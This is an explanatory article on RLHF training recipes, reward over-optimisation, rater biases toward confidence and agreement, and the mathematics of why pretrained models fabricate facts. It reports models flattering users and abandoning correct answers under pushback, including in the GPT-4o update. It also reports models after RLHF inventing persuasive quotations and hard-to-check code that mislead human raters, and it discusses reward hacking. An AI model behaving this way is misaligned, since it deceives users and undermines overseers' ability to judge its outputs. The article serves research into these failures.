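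Gao and colleagues show that a policy should not drift too far from its starting point, but not that a KL penalty is the best way to prevent this. Adding a penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only stopped the policy from drifting further, much as ending training early would. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

InstructGPT's tests with human raters are consistent with this. Ratings were best when β was around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor when it was 0 or 2. OpenAI trained for a fixed number of steps, so without a penalty the policy may have kept training past the point where its quality peaked.

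DPO has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge answers from policies trained with DPO and similar methods, and found that the formula also described their win rates. Correcting for the tendency to write longer answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Nobody had yet worked out how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied that amount without finding a law for it.

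The gold model was also a reward model and could not look up facts. If it and the smaller models both failed to penalize a type of fabrication, both scores would have stayed high while the answers became less truthful. Truthfulness could therefore start to decline before the gold score peaked.

### InstructGPT's results

Raters preferred answers from the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those from GPT-3, the same-sized model it came from, 85% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred the version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. Reinforcement learning for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3.

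The training also made the model worse at some tasks. On SQuAD 2.0, which tests answering questions from a passage and recognising when the passage has no answer, GPT-3 scored 64.3 without examples in its prompt, and its score fell to 43.7 after reinforcement learning. Raising β to 100 times its usual value did not reverse this kind of loss, but mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning brought the score back to 59.9. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models with this mixture.

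Ouyang and colleagues measured hallucination on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a text, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. Raters marked invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's.

A copy of the results table from OpenAI's announcement gives hallucination rates, combining all model sizes, of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the model with supervised fine-tuning alone and 17.2% for InstructGPT. OpenAI doesn't explain why the last figure differs from the 21% in the paper, but a chart in the paper shows the three models in the same order. On this measure, supervised fine-tuning produced the whole improvement, and InstructGPT, which also went through reinforcement learning, invented information more than twice as often as the model with supervised fine-tuning alone.

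The results on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, are very different. The table shows them as percentages for the largest models, next to the rates of invention. In the last two columns, the prompt also included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless the model was completely certain.

| Model | Invented content | True and informative | True, when told to abstain if unsure | True and informative, when told to abstain if unsure |
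|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4 | 25.1 | 43.8 | 24.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 7.8 | 27.1 | 85.2 | 20.6 |
| RLHF without pretraining text | not reported in the table | 75.2 | 94.4 | 58.8 |
| InstructGPT | 17.2 | 68.9 | 61.0 | 31.5 |

With the plain prompt, supervised fine-tuning barely improved on GPT-3, while reinforcement learning more than doubled the share of true and informative answers. When the prompt allowed the models to abstain, the supervised model avoided most falsehoods by giving little information. InstructGPT was more informative but gave false answers 39% of the time, compared with 15% for the supervised model. The version trained without pretraining text did better than both, so the reward alone can't explain InstructGPT's higher error rate on this prompt.

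These comparisons are an imperfect before-and-after test, because the supervised model in the table went through its examples 16 times, while the model that reinforcement learning started from went through them only twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. Still, the rise in invention has a plausible explanation. During training, raters put helpfulness above truthfulness, and a summary with an extra detail can seem more helpful than one without it. The supervised model may also have written shorter answers, with less room for invention.

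InstructGPT sometimes hedged unnecessarily, and it could invent evidence even while sounding cautious. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer, but then cited "some experts" who believe that a sock helps the brain leave its meditative state. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that no one could accurately predict this. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the hedging came partly from their instructions to reward humility.

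### Training recipes up to 2026

InstructGPT went through one round each of supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Developers have since added other sources of reward and many more stages.

One of the first additions was AI feedback. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, published in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a language model picks which of two answers fits a principle better. These choices train a reward model, just as human choices do. Anthropic used about 183,000 AI comparisons to teach harmlessness, along with 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. To change which behavior the AI feedback rewards, developers rewrite a principle instead of retraining raters.

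Rubric rewards make the criteria more specific by giving the judge model a checklist for each prompt, as ReVeR does. People can write the checklist too. For a question about combining two medicines, a doctor could include the exact interaction the answer should mention. The judge then only has to find it in the answer, which is easier than identifying the interaction without help. But a checklist doesn't protect against false statements that its items don't cover.

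Verifiable rewards replace the judge with a program, which can run the answer if the task is coding. A wrong result can't earn a higher reward through its style, so over-optimisation of the kind that Gao and colleagues measured is less of a concern. But the program checks only the result, so a maths solution with the right number earns full reward even if its explanation relies on a theorem that doesn't exist.

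Lambert traces how these pieces came together in published recipes. The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3, from 2024, began with supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, continued with about a million preference pairs and ended with a small run of verifiable rewards on roughly 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, moved most of the effort to verifiable rewards:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on more than 100,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning, which came from an earlier model.
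2. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards until the results stopped improving.
3. Another round of supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, mostly the best answers from the previous stage. About a quarter covered general requests instead of reasoning.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning that combined verifiable rewards with reward models for general preferences.

By 2026, several developers were training specialist models first and then merging them. In the method Xiaomi described for MiMo-V2-Flash, copies of one fine-tuned model each receive extensive further training in a single area, such as coding. A student model then generates its own answers, and at each token the relevant specialist assigns probabilities to the possible continuations. The student learns to match these probabilities, so it can acquire skills from many specialists without a single reward that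 covers everything. Moonshot's Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten. Not every company uses this approach, and the developers of ChatGPT and Claude don't publish their full training methods.

Reinforcement learning has also come to account for more of the computation used in training. According to the introduction to Lambert's RLHF Book, training DeepSeek-R1 with it took about 147,000 processor hours, around 5% of what pretraining had taken, and the share has kept growing since.

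Human preference data still matters most for qualities that are hard to define or check. Lambert gives the example of someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One answer tells them to stop overthinking it, and another acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run. A program can't verify which is better, but people can easily choose. In Lambert's view, preference training mainly shapes style and tone, while verifiable rewards improve performance where a correct result exists. Biographies, explanations and advice are full of factual claims, but usually no program can check them all, so a reward based on the preferences of people or AI judges often has to cover accuracy as well as style.

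## What human raters reward besides truth

Raters comparing two answers to a factual question can immediately see which is clearer, more confident or more agreeable, but they usually cannot tell which is true. Their choices therefore reward qualities that often accompany accuracy but can occur without it. Expressing doubt, for example, can make an answer more honest but less appealing.

### Hedging and stated confidence

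In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested how a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored different ways of answering questions about capital cities. Plain statements such as "It's Nouakchott" averaged 4.03 points. Answers that expressed certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", averaged 0.82, and hedged answers averaged −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between plain and hedged answers predicts that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time.

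The preferences in the reward model's training data were much milder. Zhou and colleagues searched four of the datasets and found hedges in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters disfavoured hedging but did not favour added certainty, so the safest style for a policy trained on such data is to state everything without either.

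Raters may have had good reason to mark hedged answers down. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and answers expressing certainty 53% of the time, so a rater who avoids hedges will often choose the better answer. But a policy can earn the same reward by stating the same guess without the hedge, and then the reader isn't warned that it may be wrong.

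Readers do use that warning. In another of the experiments, participants saw a question about an obscure capital and the opening words of an AI's answer, then decided whether to rely on it. They relied on nearly 90% of the plain answers, about the same share as for answers expressing certainty, and chose to look up about 90% of the hedged ones. In a 50-round game with feedback, the AI gave one group five wrong answers in a confident tone during the first 20 rounds. Its wording was reliable in the remaining 30, but this group made the right decision in only 86% of them, compared with 98% for a group that had instead seen five correct answers in a doubtful tone.

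A similar bias appears when models state their confidence as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of an answer and a low one (0 to 3) to another. Reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when the answer was labeled bad in the test. They also found that models' stated confidence on common-sense questions varied widely before preference training but clustered near the top of the scale afterwards.

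Leng and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as earlier evidence that RLHF tends to make models overconfident, possibly because it concentrates probability on fewer answers.

A model can become more confident without becoming worse calibrated. Researchers measure calibration with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO increases this error, but their results are mixed. For Llama 3 8B, the error fell in nine of twelve comparisons, probably in part because the model also got more answers right. For Mistral 7B, the changes were small and went in both directions.

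### How training amplifies a small bias

A mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the policy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove when this happens. They start from the ideal RLHF policy, which multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(*r*/β) and normalizes by Z(x).

Let *g* equal 1 for answers that show some behaviour, such as guessing, and 0 for all others. The average of *g* is then the share of answers that show the behaviour. After training, this share equals the reference model's average of *g* × exp(*r*/β), divided by Z(x), and Z(x) is itself the reference model's average of exp(*r*/β). Subtracting the original share gives the theorem:

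$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z(x)}$$

The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. It is positive when answers that show the behaviour tend to have larger values of exp(*r*/β), so optimisation increases any behaviour that is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward under the starting model. (Shapira and colleagues define β the other way up, as the inverse of the β in this formula, so a larger value in their paper means a weaker penalty.)

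Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to a question. It guesses confidently 40% of the time and admits ignorance 60% of the time, and the reward model scores every guess 0.3 points higher than an admission. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.3 means that only 57% of raters would prefer the guess. With β = 0.1, however, exp(0.3/0.1) is about 20, and the share of guesses rises to

$$\frac{0.4 \times 20.1}{0.4 \times 20.1 + 0.6} \approx 93\%$$

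With β = 1, guesses would rise only to 47%. These figures describe the ideal policy, so a real training run may stop well short of them.

Fine-tuning can amplify guessing even when guesses score lower on average than admissions of ignorance. Suppose admissions score 0, nine guesses in ten score −0.2, and the tenth scores 0.5 because the reward model badly overrates it. The average guess scores −0.13, but with β = 0.1 the exponential weighting favours the rare overrated guesses so strongly that guessing rises from 40% to 91%. With β = 2, the same rewards would make guessing slightly rarer. The average reward reliably predicts the direction of change only under weak optimisation.

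### Agreement with the user's beliefs

Shapira and colleagues developed the theorem to explain sycophancy, the tendency of a model to endorse what the user seems to believe even when it is false. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested. In one exchange, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it apologised and changed its answer to India. When challenged this way, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy also fell when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, by up to 27% for Llama 2.

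These errors count as hallucinations under the broad definition, since the model ends up confidently stating something false. They differ from an invented birthday because the model had already produced the right answer, so more knowledge would not have helped.

To see whether human judgements encourage this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF using 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. When the user's belief is false, these two features can favour different answers,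 and the outcome depends on which counts for more in that case.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreeing with a user's error above correcting it. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those questions, as the theory predicts, and rarer on the others. Training on such a reward would therefore reinforce some misconceptions but correct a larger number.

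Raters' bias toward agreement is easy to overstate, because agreeing with the user is often appropriate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid in three datasets of human choices: HH-RLHF, the public ranking site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. In many pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. In the rest, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

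Much of this preference concerned valid claims. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, raters preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but the less agreeable one by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple story that people teach models to flatter them. That seems right about the raters, but it is less reassuring about the training. A preference of 59% is slightly stronger than the 57% in the guessing example, and a reward model may extend the preference for agreement from valid claims to invalid ones.

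Inappropriate agreement can also come from sources other than human raters. In the same study, an AI judge graded answers against criteria that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. A small model trained on these grades agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one trained on grades from criteria that played those values down. Placing a profile of the user just before the question, without any training, raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points on average across 14 models.

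### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to reverse it three days later because it had made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including ones to the model's memory of users, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

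The checks before release relied on some of the same kinds of approval. A small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard tests also looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model anyway. It later called the release the wrong decision and said it would add tests for sycophancy.

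This is the clearest public case of the problem in a widely used product. It is weaker evidence about paid raters, who can follow instructions that ordinary users never see. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the behaviour the buttons caused.

### Approval of wrong answers

Flattery is fairly easy to spot, but training on approval may also make errors harder to detect, which would be more worrying. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking people to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, on tasks with known correct answers.

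In the question-answering task, the model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens and had to choose between two answers to a question about it, then argue for its choice. Wen and colleagues used PPO to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, once with a task-specific reward model built from human judgements of such arguments and once with a general one built from Chatbot Arena votes. They then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to decide which answer was right, using the passage, the question and the model's argument. Reading the whole passage would take most people about 15 minutes, so the raters had to skim.

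For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the problem's two simplest tests. This imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

RLHF barely improved correctness in any of the three experiments, but approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The table shows two measures of the raters' mistakes, as percentages. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted as correct, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

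| Experiment | Raters' errors, before → after | False positives, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training and wrote slightly more tests for the post-training programs.

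The model invented evidence before RLHF too, but that evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical. After RLHF, it was more convincing. In one case, the model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The model's wrong programs also became harder to read and more likely to pass the raters' own tests. One passed every test that a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program the model wrote for the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the rater's first test.

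Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found a serious weakness. On the reading task, the reward models never received the passage, so they could not check an answer against it. The policy received only about the first 480 tokens during training, and GPT-4o judged that this left out information needed for the answer in roughly 86–88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. It had little opportunity to learn to answer correctly, while plausible arguments still earned points. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

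*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to simulate people who lack the time to check a long source. They also say that popular training software commonly cuts text short.

Their original paper mentions neither choice and presents the set-up as a standard form of RLHF. The figures are best read as showing what can happen when a reward has no access to the evidence. This is still common. A reward model scoring a biography, for example, usually has no source to check the answer against and must rely on whatever facts its parameters encode.

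### Correcting the reward

One possible repair is to subtract points for agreement. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest change to the trained policy that stops RLHF from making sycophancy more common. It amounts to subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief:

$$\lambda = \beta \log \frac{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ over agreeing answers}}{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ over correcting answers}}$$

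If this number is negative, no penalty is necessary. If agreeing answers all scored 0.3 points more than corrections, the penalty would be 0.3. The model would then agree as often as it did before RLHF, so the penalty would prevent new sycophancy but not remove what was already there.

Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman had already tried a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect signs of sycophancy in a reward model's internal activity, and lowered the reward when the probe detected them. This reduced sycophantic behaviour in several open models. It is not yet clear how much of the benefit of ordinary preference training remains under such a penalty.

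The harder problem is knowing when to penalise agreement. Penalising all of it would also punish a model for confirming true beliefs, so the developer has to know which beliefs are false. The model could also learn to imply agreement in ways the detector misses.

Leng and colleagues tried to correct the reward for stated confidence instead. In one method, they trained the reward model further on copies of the same answer with different confidence scores, so that high confidence earned more on answers that raters had preferred and less on answers they had rejected. Their other method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during PPO:

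$$\text{new reward} = r + 2\,(r - \bar{r})\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here *r* is the score of the answer with its confidence statement removed, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and *s* is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. At 90% confidence, an answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 points, and an answer that scores one point below average loses 0.8.

This worked best on tasks the model was already fairly good at. When Llama 3 8B answered common-sense questions directly, its calibration error was 17.3% after ordinary PPO, 12.1% with the retrained reward model and 4.6% with the adjusted score. Accuracy stayed at about 77%. When the model answered maths problems without showing any working, it got only about a tenth right, and its calibration error remained at 80% or more.

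Even the good result is limited. The adjustment made the model's general level of confidence more realistic, but its confidence in a particular answer revealed little more than before about whether that answer was right. On the common-sense questions, stated confidence scored 0.58 at separating right answers from wrong ones, with or without the adjustment, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both methods also use the raters' preferences in place of the truth, so if a reward model overrates a false answer, the adjusted score gives the policy extra reward for stating it confidently.

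### Better-informed raters

A more direct approach is to give whoever supplies the reward a way to check the answers. Truthfulness counted in an answer's favour in Sharma and colleagues' analysis, which suggests that fabrication is rewarded only because raters fail to notice it. If so, helping raters detect it should make it less common.

The best evidence comes from Chandna and colleagues' rerun of Wen and colleagues' experiment. They gave both the policy and the general reward model the full story, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the story for the policy and again hid it from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the story therefore accounts for much of the gain. The reward model was trained on ordinary Chatbot Arena votes, with no special training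 in catching errors.

Wen and colleagues also trained their models on a reward for true correctness. Correctness improved, and false positives rose much less than with the original rewards, but approval hardly rose and in some cases fell. On the reading task, the reward covered only the choice of answer, so the model's explanations were generally unconvincing and raters often marked themselves unsure. A company that chose between the two versions by approval might well have released the less accurate one.

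Extra time alone may not be enough. The people whose judgements were behind the task-specific reward had no time limit, but they couldn't see the whole story either, and that reward produced the largest rise in raters' errors. Hiring more raters doesn't remove a bias they share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue this about raters working under stress, though they haven't yet tested whether such stress affects the labels.

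These experiments are good evidence that an informed reward improves accuracy, but they don't show that informed human raters reduce fabrication. Chandna and colleagues used no human raters and counted correct choices, not invented quotations. Skywork's raters looked up facts, and their labels produced a better reward model, but that comparison didn't extend to training a policy. A direct test would give sources to one group of raters but not another, train a policy on each group's labels, and count the false claims each policy makes.

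## Why pretraining leads to fabricated facts

Language models fabricate facts even before they are trained on human feedback. GPT-3, which had not been fine-tuned, often invented information. False statements in the training data are one cause, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would fabricate some facts even if every sentence in its training data were true.

### From generating text to judging it

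The proof compares two tasks. In the first, a model generates a text, and its error rate is the probability that the text contains an error. The second, called Is-It-Valid, is a yes-or-no test of whether a given text is valid. Half of the test items come from the same source as the training data, so they are all valid. The other half are plausible errors, picked uniformly at random.

A language model can take this test without further training, because it already gives every text a probability. A text counts as valid if its probability is above a threshold, and as an error otherwise. The threshold is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Theorem 1 then connects the two tasks:

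$$\text{err} \ge 2 \times \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the model's error rate when it generates text, err_iiv is its error rate on the test, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts. The generation error rate is at least twice the test error rate, minus two corrections. The first, |V|/|E|, is tiny when erroneous texts far outnumber valid ones. The second, δ, measures miscalibration.

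Suppose the only possible texts are statements of ten people's birthdays, and people write about all ten equally often. With 365 possible dates for each person, there are 3,650 possible statements, of which ten are true. The training data covers eight of the ten people. A good predictor assigns a probability of 10% to the true statement about each of those eight, which leaves 20% for the two missing people. Because nothing in the data favours one date over another for them, the predictor spreads this 20% evenly over their 730 possible statements. Each therefore has a probability of 1/3,650, just below the threshold of 1/3,640.

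On the test, this model classifies the true birthdays of the two missing people as invalid. Those birthdays make up a fifth of the valid half, so the model misclassifies 10% of all items. Since δ is zero here, Theorem 1 gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 10% − 10/3,640, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because the model generates a birthday for one of the missing people 20% of the time, and one in 365 of those birthdays is correct.

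The general proof handles two kinds of mistake. The first is giving an error a probability above 1/|E|. The model then generates that error at least twice as often as it appears in the test, where errors make up only half of the items. The second is giving valid texts a probability below this threshold, as in the birthday example. If such texts make up a fifth of real writing, a calibrated model produces below-threshold text a fifth of the time. Almost all of that text is wrong, because valid texts are few and those below the threshold make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output.

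### What the calibration term means

δ is the difference between how often the model generates texts that it puts above the threshold and how often those texts occur in real writing. In the example both figures are 80%, so δ is zero. A δ of zero is a much weaker requirement than calibration usually involves, because it concerns a single threshold. A model that gave every text the same probability would meet it without having learned anything.

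Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model put 90% of its probability above the threshold when only 80% of real text belonged there, scaling those probabilities down slightly would improve its predictions. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the pretraining loss under this kind of rescaling, so when δ is large, the loss can still be reduced.

A model can avoid errors by giving up calibration. In the birthday example, it could assign 12.5% to each of the eight known statements and zero to everything else. It would never be wrong, but δ would be 20%, because the model would assign zero probability to a fifth of what people write. The theorem therefore constrains errors strongly only in base models, whose training rewards prediction. Fine-tuning can make a model less calibrated and reduce its errors.

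It is less certain how well real base models satisfy the condition than that the mathematics is correct. The usual evidence is a chart in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which shows that the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala (2023) reprint the chart in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, but note that it measures calibration on a multiple-choice exam, not over everything a model might write.

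### Spelling, letter counting and birthdays

Researchers have studied the causes of misclassification for decades, so they can use Theorem 1 to predict which errors a base model will make. Spelling is easy to classify. A text such as "Greatings. How kan eye help?" breaks patterns that occur millions of times in the training data, so a model can reject it without having seen it before. Base models therefore make few spelling mistakes.

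Counting letters also follows a simple rule, but the model may represent words in a form that hides the letters. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, OpenAI describes asking DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials, it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as tokens, something like D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as letters, so more facts about DEEPSEEK would not have helped. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, got the right answer, 1, by spelling the word out one letter at a time.

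The same problem can be proved to occur in a trigram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", the model uses only "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability after both, and likewise "his mind". If the two prompts are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

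Pretraining pushes a model most directly towards fabrication when a fact is missing from the data and follows no pattern, as with birthdays. A model cannot infer anything about one person's birthday from a million other people's, and a larger model or a better representation would not help.

Real errors can have several causes at once. OpenAI's preprint also lists false training text, questions unlike anything in the training data, and problems that are too hard to compute, such as decrypting a message without the key.

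### Facts that appear only once

How often a base model fabricates birthdays depends on how many are missing from its training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate this from the training data itself, using a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. It requires only the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose question no other example answers. Suppose a dataset has ten birthday statements: five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about two people with obituaries in a local paper. Two of the ten statements are singletons, so the singleton rate is 20%, even though half of the people appear only once.

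This works because the next statement someone writes is in nearly the same position as one set aside at random from the ten. There is a 20% chance that the statement set aside is a singleton, meaning that none of the other nine covers the same person. There is therefore about a 20% chance that the next statement concerns a person missing from the data. Turing's method requires no assumption about how often people write about each person, and the estimate becomes very accurate in large samples. With 100 million examples, it is almost certainly within about a tenth of a percentage point of the true probability, according to a formula in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues.

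A calibrated model has to leave about this much probability for statements about missing people, and nearly all the dates it fills in will be wrong. Theorem 3 makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99%, a model trained on *N* examples satisfies

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where sr is the singleton rate and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, which is 364 for a birthday. The error rate counts wrong answers as a share of all responses, including abstentions. The theorem assumes that each correct answer is random and independent of the others, and that there is only one way to write it.

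Take a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million training examples and perfect calibration. The second term is 2/364, or 0.5 percentage points. The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.4, so the third term is 145.5/10,000, or about 1.5 points. The guaranteed error rate is therefore 20 − 0.5 − 1.5, or about 18%. Kalai and colleagues round this up in their main text, where they write that such a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The guarantee is weaker with fewer examples:

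| Training examples | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 10 million | 15.3% |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 330,000 or fewer | None |

The third term allows for chance, and with a small sample it is so large that the proof can't rule anything out. This doesn't mean that models trained on less data fabricate less.

The supplement also describes a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the minimum. It memorises every birthday in its data, abstains as often as the training text does, and otherwise picks a date at random for anyone it hasn't seen. With 100 million examples, its error rate is almost certainly no more than 20.1%, so the lower bound of 18% can't be raised much.

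The capitals of countries appear often in any large dataset, so their singleton rate is close to zero. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect base models to get them wrong, and they rarely do. But collecting more text doesn't necessarily lower the singleton rate for obscure facts. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once no matter how large the dataset grows, because new text brings new one-off facts. Minutes of a town meeting, for example, might record dozens of things that nobody writes down again.

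### Clean data and "I don't know"

Removing false statements from the training data would stop a model from learning them, but it wouldn't affect this result, because the theorems already assume data with no errors. The model invents a birthday when the data doesn't contain the right one, so deleting wrong birthdays wouldn't prevent this.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data can lower the error rate, but a base model learns from them how often writers abstain, which has little to do with what the model itself has learned. Theorem 3 allows for such examples and counts every abstention as valid. Suppose a developer takes the 100 million birthday statements and adds 100 million replies of "I don't know", spread evenly over the same questions. The singleton rate falls to 10%, and the error rate falls with it. But the model now abstains half the time on every question, including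 the one about Einstein, and about a fifth of the dates it gives are still wrong.

The abstentions would help much more if they were about the people missing from the model's data. People writing ordinary text don't know who those people will be, but a developer can find out by questioning the model after pretraining, so these abstentions should be taught during fine-tuning.

A model can avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, or by only reciting passages from its error-free training data. OpenAI's preprint points out that both kinds of model predict text very poorly, so pretraining would never produce them.

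### Why invented references are different

Made-up books and articles are among the best-known hallucinations, but the singleton rate doesn't explain them well. Authors and publishers want people to find their work, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its author's web page, on a CV and in several indexes. Few references should be singletons, apart from very recent ones. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge this in their original paper, as do Kalai and colleagues in the later one.

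They suggest that the model is the cause instead. A database built from the same training text could store every title exactly. A neural network has to store titles in the same parameters as everything else it learns, and it may keep only an inexact version of a title it has met several times. If so, a better model or a database lookup could largely eliminate invented references without any new facts in the training data.

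Recent progress is consistent with this. *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more*, a Russian news report by Gubailovsky, describes a finding by Stanford researchers that the newest models almost never cite works that don't exist. These models were also fine-tuned, so the improvement may not have come from better storage of facts.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala proved a precursor of Theorem 3 for a model that generates text without a prompt and never abstains. Such a model's error rate is at least the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, minus miscalibration and some small terms. Their main example is a post about lunch: "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria". If half of such posts report something that appears nowhere else in the data, about half of the lunches that a calibrated model describes will be fictitious.

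The proof assumes that false statements far outnumber true ones and that every unseen statement is about equally likely to be true. Someone who eats the same lunch every day breaks the second assumption, because a model could learn the habit and correctly describe a lunch that was not in its training data. Kalai and Vempala state that their result does not make hallucination inevitable, since training after pretraining can reduce it, though this worsens calibration.

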